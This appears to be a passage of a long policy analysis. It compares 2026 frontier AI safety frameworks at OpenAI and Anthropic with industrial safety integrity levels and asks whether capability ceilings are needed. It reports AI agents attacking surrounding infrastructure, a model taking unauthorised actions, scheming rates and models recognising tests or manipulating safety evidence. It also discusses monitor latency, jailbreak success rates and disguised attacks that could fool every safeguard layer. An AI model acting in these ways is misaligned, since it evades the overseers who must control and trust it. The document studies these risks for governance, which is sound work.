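The new monitoring also requires extra computing power. Detectors that need little computing power examine everything the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the percentage applies only to monitored computing.

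In the IEC's terms this monitoring is a safety function, since it detects a dangerous condition and responds to it. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could have up to an hour to act, whereas the vessel's shutdown closes the valve in two seconds. For the public version of Astra, OpenAI described classifiers that stop suspicious activity automatically, which should remove most of that delay.

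### The Critical designation and the terms of release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post, it said its safeguards were good enough for release.

The evidence on the model's abilities was strong. Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

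OpenAI attached conditions to the release. Access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers, then to users of Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defensive work. The model would refuse more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. By December the public could use a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

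OpenAI published some test results for the safeguards. On its set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the remaining 8.5% were a PFD, it would fall just inside SIL 1. That is nearly five times better than the older model, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

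This reading of the figure is harsh, because refusals are only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers also screen requests, and OpenAI looks for abusive accounts afterwards. A fair judgement would need a failure rate for all the layers together under sustained attack. OpenAI said it would give more detail in the system card, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release.

The results on the model's own conduct look better. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with traps that showed whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. With the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none. How much Astra's result shows depends on how many tests were run. Because the test is modelled on OpenAI's own last accident, it may also miss a different kind of accident.

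### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped some training over the summer. It paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. So both companies first paused because something had gone wrong, before either had declared that it had crossed an upper threshold.

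Anthropic's research threshold requires that the pace of AI progress double and that the company think continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. Zinner notes that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

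In the earlier example, where a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, the threshold is a factor of 81, and a speed-up of 1.97 gives a factor of about 76. The available measurements are far too rough to distinguish the two. METR published its main findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speed-up as 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range corresponds to factors from 17 to 729.

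METR had good access for an outsider. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited in METR's researchers, who worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which it found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI itself.

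Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by 15 July, but that view doesn't cover the following months.

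Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale. It filed three versions in 15 days. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

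The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. This is compatible with the November determination, which concerned the pace of progress the company expected, not the abilities of one model. Similarly, the pressure in the vessel can be below the limit but rising fast enough to exceed it soon.

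Using forecasts has a clear safety advantage. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind the result is months old, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders can examine a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were redacted, and Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't specify which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

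### The measures of 30 November

Meeting the threshold triggered the company's existing plans for automated research, including the logging of critical development work. Anthropic explained the logging to investors in the prospectus, warning that the organisation might lose track of some processes as Claude speeds up its work. The company was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the company had activated part of its policy just before the share sale.

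The offering raised $81 billion, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei published an essay describing voluntary, unilateral measures. News organisations disagreed about the main one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) specifies that the delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, and lasts until at least January. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), gives the same account. Eadicicco instead reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

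A delay in pretraining postpones the creation of a more capable model, whereas a pause in general release keeps a finished model from the public but still lets the company's own staff use it. The difference matters for this threshold because the danger in automated research comes from that internal use. There is stronger evidence for the delay in pretraining, though Anthropic may have done both.

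Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. This gives testers some time to find a flaw before the model can pass it on or hide it. METR's study took about 11 weeks, so an outside review of similar depth would fit into the wait only if it began before the model was finished. The company had also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. Amodei had proposed this in September.

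The size of the delay is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose that progress is running at twice the normal rate and that it stops completely for six weeks. Over a year the company would still make this much progress:

2 × (46 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.8 normal years

In practice, progress would not stop, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while pretraining waits. The delay is therefore much too short to bring the pace back to normal, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time for a particular piece of work. According to Ortutay, Amodei said the company wanted to strengthen security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

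Techkoll reports that, before the essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, responded to the essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz replies that the same lead also pulls others into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes.

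Whether that reply succeeds depends on how far careful work can reduce the risk, and a six-week delay can't settle that question. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but doubts that they will be enough for much more capable ones. He also complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it.

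A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the first prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. The company then delayed a model on its own. The cost of the delay was limited, but the prediction was wrong, at least in its strict form.

### Whether the standard came before the threshold

OpenAI had published no safeguards for Critical models when it trained and first tested Astra. It wrote the requirements in the weeks after the break-in and the August results. The equivalent in a process plant would be designing the shutdown system after the vessel had been filled with gas.

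In OpenAI's defence, it acted before it was certain, requiring monitoring for all use of Astra with software tools from 7 August, 25 days before the formal designation. It could also draw on lessons from a recent real failure, which a list written in April 2025 would have lacked.

One of OpenAI's findings weakens that second point, however. The company later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not applied it in its research environment. A written rule about which kinds of work must have those safeguards could have fixed this without new science.

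Anthropic had written more down beforehand. In February, nine months before the determination, it had listed its plans for automated research, but those plans describe work to do and set no standard for the result. The delay and the 14-day wait came 20 days after the determination, so no one who read the policy in October could have predicted either.

### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI made the decision itself, on the advice of its own Safety Advisory Group. In August the company also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities. Such tests can show that a company has underestimated its model, but the company still decides how much protection the model's abilities require.

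Anthropic did not publish a comparable judgement with its determination. METR's finding of low risk covered only models that existed in mid-July, but the determination concerned models that did not yet exist. Anthropic promised further reports.

Investors cannot easily overrule the people who will make that judgement. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. This protects a decision to delay from shareholders who want faster growth, but would equally protect a decision to go ahead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

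The two cases also bear on the worry that a company which judges its own models will avoid declaring a threshold crossed. Anthropic declared a crossing early, based on forecasts, nine days before its shares began trading. That is to its credit, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. OpenAI, which faced a heavier obligation, disclosed its suspicion promptly but made the formal designation only when it was ready to call its safeguards sufficient. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these are consistent with companies declaring a crossing more readily when doing so burdens them less.

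### Whether either company reduced the hazard

OpenAI relied mostly on safeguards around the model, such as isolation, monitoring and restricted access, which leave it as capable as before. Restricted access does lower the risk, as keeping people away from the vessel does, because fewer users can reach the most dangerous abilities. Training Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but it changes what the model tends to do and leaves its ability to find and exploit flaws intact. The only step that limited this ability was the hold on large training runs for future versions, and that hold ended on 28 August.

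Anthropic's delay in pretraining was closer to hazard reduction, because a model that hasn't been trained can't speed up research or escape control. The benefit lasts only as long as the delay, just as a plant that postpones a gas delivery is safer only until the gas arrives. Neither company announced that it would make a model less capable than it had planned.

### What would have counted as a reason to stop

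On a strict reading, the halt in OpenAI's framework never took effect, because the company designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post. OpenAI had already stopped a good deal of work, but it chose which work to stop. It also restarted a large run four days before the designation. If the halt had applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability, it would have begun on 7 August and covered all development of the model, including the smaller runs that continued.

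OpenAI also had a stop rule for individual runs, which required a pause when staff couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The decision to release Astra had no definite trigger or time limit. OpenAI had to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it published no figure at which they would have failed. A reader therefore can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% in the jailbreak tests would have stopped the public release.

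Anthropic has committed to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Neither clearly applied in November, because OpenAI was also reporting rapid progress in its research. Amodei therefore used the company's freedom to pause and chose the length of the delay himself.

The two companies also described the end of a pause differently. OpenAI restarted its large run once it had put new security and safety requirements in place, so the restart depended on a condition, though OpenAI set and checked that condition itself. News reports of Anthropic's delay give a minimum length and a month. Because the delay is described as "at least" that long, Anthropic could extend it if the security work is unfinished in January, but it would not be required to.

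## Does the case for a ceiling carry over to frontier models?

When OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient and Anthropic delayed its next model, neither company published a level of capability at which its safeguards would no longer be enough. The reasoning behind the SIL 4 limit suggests that such a level exists. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Developers can demonstrate only a limited amount of risk reduction from their safeguards.
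2. The hazard grows as models become more capable.
3. There is a level of risk that society will tolerate, and no more.
4. So at some level of capability, no safeguards that a developer can demonstrate will bring the risk down to the tolerable level.
5. A developer's framework should therefore state where that level lies and what happens when a model reaches it.

The fourth statement depends on the first three and on how fast safeguards improve. The fifth is a recommendation, and somebody could accept the other four and still reject it. Anthropic comes close to doing so, since it says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of the most advanced AI but doesn't promise to stop before building it.

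### A misuse example with invented numbers

Suppose that people make 20 serious attempts a year to carry out a mass-casualty attack with the help of a certain model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without safeguards, each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding:

20 attempts × 0.05 = 1 success per year

If the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁶ a year, or one success in a million years, the safeguards have to make successes a million times rarer. If the developer runs 4,600 realistic test attacks and the safeguards stop them all, the formula for failure-free tests supports a failure probability of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, a thousandfold reduction. The remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from elsewhere, such as a less capable model or better public defences against the attack.

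The table varies the model's ability and the number of attackers.

| Model | Attempts per year | Chance of success without safeguards | Successes per year without safeguards | Reduction needed | Still missing after 4,600 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 0.005% | 0.001 | 1,000 | Nothing |
| The model above | 20 | 5% | 1 | 1 million | A factor of 1,000 |
| More capable | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 million | A factor of 10,000 |
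| More capable, with more attackers | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 million | A factor of 100,000 |

The weak model is exactly at the ceiling. It gives a serious attempt a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding, and the developer's evidence is just enough. For a more capable model, the developer needs more evidence or some other way to reduce the risk.

The result also depends on what counts as one test. In the example, each test is a complete campaign by a determined attacker. If the developer had tested single requests instead, and each attacker could make 100 independent requests, the chance that at least one got through would be:

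1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The safeguards would then reduce the risk about tenfold instead of a thousandfold. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because a single harmful answer rarely gives anyone a working weapon. But a developer that reports blocking thousands of requests has not shown that it would block the same proportion of campaigns.

### How much risk reduction developers can demonstrate

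Developers use several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds: training the model to behave well, running it in a sealed-off environment, blocking dangerous activity and monitoring what it does. Suppose a misuse attempt has to get past the model's refusal, a blocking filter and a monitor, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million attempts, which meets the target in the example. The developer would need only 460 tests of each safeguard without a failure.

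So the first premise is false if the layers are independent. But suppose that one attack in 1,000 uses a disguise, such as coded language, that fools the model, the filter and the monitor. The combined failure probability is then at least 10⁻³, however well the layers stop other attacks. To show that shared failures occur in fewer than one in a million attacks, the developer would have to test all three layers together 4.6 million times, with attacks as inventive as the real ones. Automated systems can run that many attacks, but showing that the attacks are inventive enough is much harder.

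McDermid and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the shortage of evidence. Google DeepMind's first framework proposed a safety case showing that a model would keep the number of incidents below a set limit. For the most serious harms, any number above zero seems too many. McDermid and colleagues propose counting each time a safeguard has to act as an incident, since several safeguards would still have to fail before anyone came to harm. Developers could then measure something that happens often, but they would still need to know how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail together.

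Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were much less optimistic about safeguards in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (February 2025). They judged virtually all guardrails inadequate or unreliable, because people could get around them with jailbreaks or remove them with further training. They therefore recommended setting some thresholds as if the model had no guardrails.

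That judgement now looks too broad for closed models, whose developers have since improved their filters and can withdraw a model quickly. It still applies to models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the developer can neither monitor nor recall. If nobody can show that the safeguards on such a model survive retraining, there is no demonstrated risk reduction (a factor of one), and the ceiling in the example would fall from one chance in 20,000 per attempt to one in 20 million.

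Many safeguards on AI models are themselves AI models, and older engineering standards discourage the use of AI in safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, report that the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against AI for functions at SIL 2 or above. They explain that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, predictable, understandable and testable. They treat this advice as a ban in practice. They find similar restrictions in the standards for trains, machinery and process plants, although the automotive standard ISO 26262 doesn't mention AI.

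If engineers followed the advice for a filter that guards a frontier model, they could claim no more than SIL 1 for it, which means at most a hundredfold reduction in risk. The advice is at least 16 years old and is weak evidence of how well today's filters work. The reasons behind it are less dated, since developers still can't fully explain or predict what a large neural network will do.

Present evidence supports the first premise for complex safeguards under deliberate attack, but not a universal limit like the IEC's 10⁻⁵. A developer with better tests or a truly different kind of safeguard could justify a larger claim.

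### Whether the hazard grows with capability

The second premise has some support because many useful abilities are also dangerous. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. But they call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. They warn that companies may set their thresholds too low if they consider only whether a harm is possible and not how likely it is.

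McDermid and colleagues go further, arguing that Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are neither hazards nor failure modes in the safety engineering sense. A model that could acquire computers and run copies of itself might do so to draw cats, search for signs of cancer or cause harm. In their view, nobody can assess the risk without knowing how people will use the model. For example, a humanoid robot working among frail people in a care home needs limits on its strength, while one in a factory may mainly need a reliable way to be disabled before maintenance.

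This objection is convincing for an AI system built for one job, but weaker for a general-purpose model with very many users, because the developer has to assume that somebody will try almost every use, including hostile ones. McDermid and colleagues also give the premise some support by describing the ability to speed up AI research as a possible common cause of the other dangers. A model with that ability could bring several hazards closer at once.

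Greater capability can also reduce risk. A model that finds software flaws helps the software's owners as well as attackers, and if the owners repair the flaws first, attacks may become less likely to succeed. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from one danger to another, because people can install a software patch in days but can't produce and distribute a vaccine that fast.

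Another difficulty is that capability isn't a single quantity. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) complain that writers on frontier AI rarely define capability and usually just give a few examples. They quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which defines it as the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. By that definition, a model can become far better at chemistry while barely improving at hacking. A ceiling for AI would therefore have to be set separately for each danger, as capability thresholds already are.

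### Comparing SILs with AI safety levels

Feakins and colleagues see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels as potential counterparts to SILs. The main difference they identify is that industry standards support SILs, whereas the AI levels come from voluntary commitments. They would like equivalent standards for the individual hazards the AI levels cover, though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

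A more basic difference is that a SIL grades a protective function and can change while the hazard stays the same, whereas an ASL is a response to a property of the hazard source. Under Anthropic's older policies, two models with the same ability to help build weapons would both have needed ASL-3, even if one had a hundred times as many users.

The absence of a SIL 5 is therefore no reason to rule out an ASL-5. Anthropic could keep adding levels as long as models bring new dangers, just as a chemical company can build a plant that stores more gas. The limit on credit could carry over, however. A framework could cap the risk reduction that a developer may claim for any one group of safeguards with shared weaknesses, whatever the level's number.

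The scale in Google DeepMind's first framework was closer to the SIL table because it graded the protections. McDermid and colleagues summarise its four levels of control on a released model. The first consisted of safety training and filters. The second was the industry's full range of safeguards with periodic test attacks, and the third was a safety case backed by such attacks. The fourth and highest level required the developer to prevent all access to the dangerous ability, which the company described as an open research problem.

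### What level of risk is tolerable

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe AI risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not then appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. There is still no agreed figure, so the third premise may seem to assume the hardest part of the argument.

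Regulators in older industries have chosen their figures in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied another industry or country. This has produced some agreement on individual risk, for which many regulators use one death in a million per year, but very little on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 10⁻¹¹ a year in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

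If each successful attack in the misuse example killed 1,000 people, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk a millionfold by the British figure and 100 billion times by the Swiss one. There is a ceiling under either figure, but if each new generation of models made the hazard ten times greater (another invented number), models would reach it five generations sooner under the Swiss figure. This is a serious problem in practice, because five generations may be longer than anyone can plan for, and someone who knows only that a ceiling exists can't tell whether the next model will cross it.

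The figure also has to cover a defined set of risks. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same in total. Similarly, if ten AI developers were each allowed to impose a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, the total allowed would be 10⁻⁵ a year. Somebody would have to divide the total among the companies, as a plant team divides the needed risk reduction among its protections.

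Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in setting the limit before a model is built, because a company that already has the model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. But a limit also creates an incentive to produce a low estimate. They therefore suggest that separate assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring the materials and releasing the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Until estimates improve, they want the limits to inform decisions but not determine them. This is a good reason to express a binding ceiling in terms of capability.

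Raman and colleagues also find no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of the worst outcomes, but they don't see this as a reason to wait. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that developers act when a model substantially increases risk, before the increase becomes severe. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

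They also suggest comparing the upper end of an uncertain estimate, rather than its average, with the limit. This matters a great deal when tests find no failures. After 4,600 tests without a failure, the observed failure rate is zero, and a company that used this figure would never reach a ceiling. The upper bound at 99% confidence is 10⁻³, which produces the ceiling in the misuse example.

### When the worst outcome has no upper limit

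Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humanity. As Feakins and colleagues point out, the severity of such an outcome seems infinite. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite, and no safeguard can reduce it to a tolerable level. The ceiling would be low enough to rule out any model with the slightest chance of causing the outcome.

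They look to the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test for a solution. The test originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and an operator typically passes it once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the test vague and blame it for both harmful caution and holding back innovation.

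With a finite severity, the test gives an answer, though an expensive one. Suppose that extinction means 8 billion deaths and that an analyst values preventing each death at $2 million, an invented figure. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth:

8 billion × $2 million × 10⁻⁶ = $16 billion

If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit, a company would have to spend up to $160 billion on that reduction, about twice what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The figure would be higher if future generations were counted.

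The test doesn't work with an infinite severity, because any reduction in probability then has infinite value. No finite cost is disproportionate, so the developer could never justify ending its efforts to reduce the risk and releasing the model. There may also be some chance that abandoning AI would lead to extinction, for instance in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Developing AI and abandoning it would then both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer either.

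Even when the test works, it applies only to risks below the level at which people must refuse them outright, so it needs a ceiling and can't replace one. Feakins and colleagues also leave the judgement about disproportionate cost to a "risk owner", which for a frontier model would usually be the developer. The developer receives much of the benefit, while people all over the world bear the risk.

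A more practical approach is to limit the probability of extinction directly, without multiplying it by anything, which avoids the infinite product. Regulators already set separate frequency limits for accidents that kill many people. The limit chosen for extinction would be partly arbitrary, as it is for a chemical plant. Showing that a model met the limit would be harder than choosing it, because no test can include extinction itself. The evidence would have to concern events that might lead to extinction.

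### Whether safeguards could keep pace

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth statement needs one more assumption. Let H be the frequency of harm without safeguards, R the demonstrated risk reduction and T the tolerable frequency. A model is acceptable as long as:

H ÷ R ≤ T

A ceiling exists only if H ÷ R eventually exceeds T. If each generation of models increased both the hazard and the demonstrated risk reduction tenfold, the ratio would stay the same and developers would never reach a ceiling.

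This is plausible because capable models can help protect people from other models. They can review more activity than human staff could, and Anthropic's automated system has outperformed the company's bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks. Training can also improve a model's conduct. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts. The method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If those rates applied in real use, the improvement would be at least tenfold.

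Some hazards can also grow only up to a limit. In the misuse example, 20 attempts a year can't produce more than 20 successes. If the number of attackers and the damage from each attack stayed the same, a reduction by a factor of 20 million would be enough for any model, however capable. But a model that made attacks easy would probably attract more attackers, and a better weapon would kill more people.

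The main reply is that R is the risk reduction a developer can demonstrate, which can fall even while the true reduction rises. A more capable model may be better behaved but also better at recognising tests, so the same clean test record is weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic warns that such a model may also be able to manipulate the evidence behind a risk assessment. Safeguards can also lag behind capabilities. OpenAI wrote its safeguards for Astra after the model had shown its abilities, and if that pattern continues, each new model will spend some time above the ceiling even if safeguards eventually catch up.

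The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, at any given time, some level of capability is beyond the available evidence. It doesn't prove that a permanent ceiling exists. The IEC's limit is provisional in the same way.

### Whether one developer should stop alone

The simplest response to reaching the ceiling is to stop. This is uncontroversial for the pressure vessel, because shutting down one plant doesn't make an explosion at another more likely. Anthropic argues that AI is different, because a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would also lose its ability to do safety research. In February 2026 the company accepted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

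Invented numbers help to show when the argument works. Suppose that a careful company's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models together carry a 5% chance. If the company stops, its own 1% disappears. The total risk rises only if the rivals' risk goes above about 6%, either because they take less care or because nobody else finds the safety measures they would have copied. For small probabilities, the condition is:

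increase in rivals' risk > risk from the company's own models

Anthropic's policy explains why the left side might be large but doesn't estimate either side. The right side grows as the company's models become more dangerous. If those models carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, stopping would be the worse choice only if it raised the rivals' risk from 5% to more than about 15%. So unless the effect of stopping on the rivals' risk grows just as fast, the argument gets weaker as models become more dangerous and the need for a ceiling increases.

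A related defence is that a company should answer only for its marginal risk, the risk it adds to the existing risk. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase must be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether the existing risk should include the risk from today's AI models, or from those that competitors are expected to release. If it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

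Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a slippery slope. Suppose that every new release adds no more than 10% to the risk from the models already available, and that everyone accepts this as a small increase. After 20 releases, the risk has grown to:

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times its original level

Each company can truthfully say that it added little risk. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would prevent the drift, but it could also block a release that made no real difference because attackers already had an equivalent model.

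Anthropic has placed conditions on its use of the defence. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures would help outsiders judge the decision, but they do not limit the total risk.

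The collective-action problem casts doubt on one developer halting alone, but it also supports a ceiling that binds every developer. Anthropic wrote that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, with countries aligning their rules. Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) similarly argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

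The objection also applies much less to short pauses, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, because a company that waits a few weeks falls behind its competitors far less than one that stops indefinitely.

The objection also doesn't excuse a company from saying where its ceiling is. A developer could publish the point at which its evidence runs out and the conditions under which it would continue anyway. Koessler and colleagues describe responses short of a halt, such as notifying a regulator that can veto the decision or requiring further tests by outsiders. The fifth statement therefore holds in part. A company has a strong case for naming its ceiling whatever its rivals do, but whether it should stop there alone depends on how they would respond.

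### Whether a safety case can replace a ceiling

Instead of fixing a ceiling, a framework could require a separate safety case for each model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this method because developers can use whatever evidence suits a particular system, and because it should remain useful as AI changes. A safety case has four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which the case holds.

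Habli and colleagues trace Britain's use of safety cases to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The idea was that a regulator should set the goals and let operators decide how to reach them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing technology, and that reasoning fits frontier AI well.

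Safety cases have also failed. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues support the method but acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted it mainly because it seems sensible.

Feakins and colleagues describe what a more serious safety case for a frontier model would contain. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from the rest, and then record the remaining risk for the risk owner to accept or reject. In their example, a model has learned about weapons from its training data, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove that knowledge completely. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, finds that this is imperfect, and adds deliberative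 alignment. The risk owner may also have to accept a side effect of the training, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

This procedure shows who accepted the remaining risk and why, but it doesn't determine how much risk is too much. A safety case can't succeed or fail until its first part, the objectives, sets a tolerable level of risk, so the method still depends on the third premise. A framework can also combine this procedure with a ceiling, as Britain's nuclear regulator does with its claim limit of 10⁻⁴.

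Feakins and colleagues might resist a rigid ceiling because they object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards. But they also favour standards similar to SILs for particular hazards. The two positions are compatible if the ceiling limits only how strong a claim can be and leaves developers free to choose their arguments. Levels can also determine when a developer has to make a safety case. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which connects its capability levels to risk assessments, safety cases and a governance review.

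OpenAI began to apply safety cases to training in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

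*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several ways to stop a training run under OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case.

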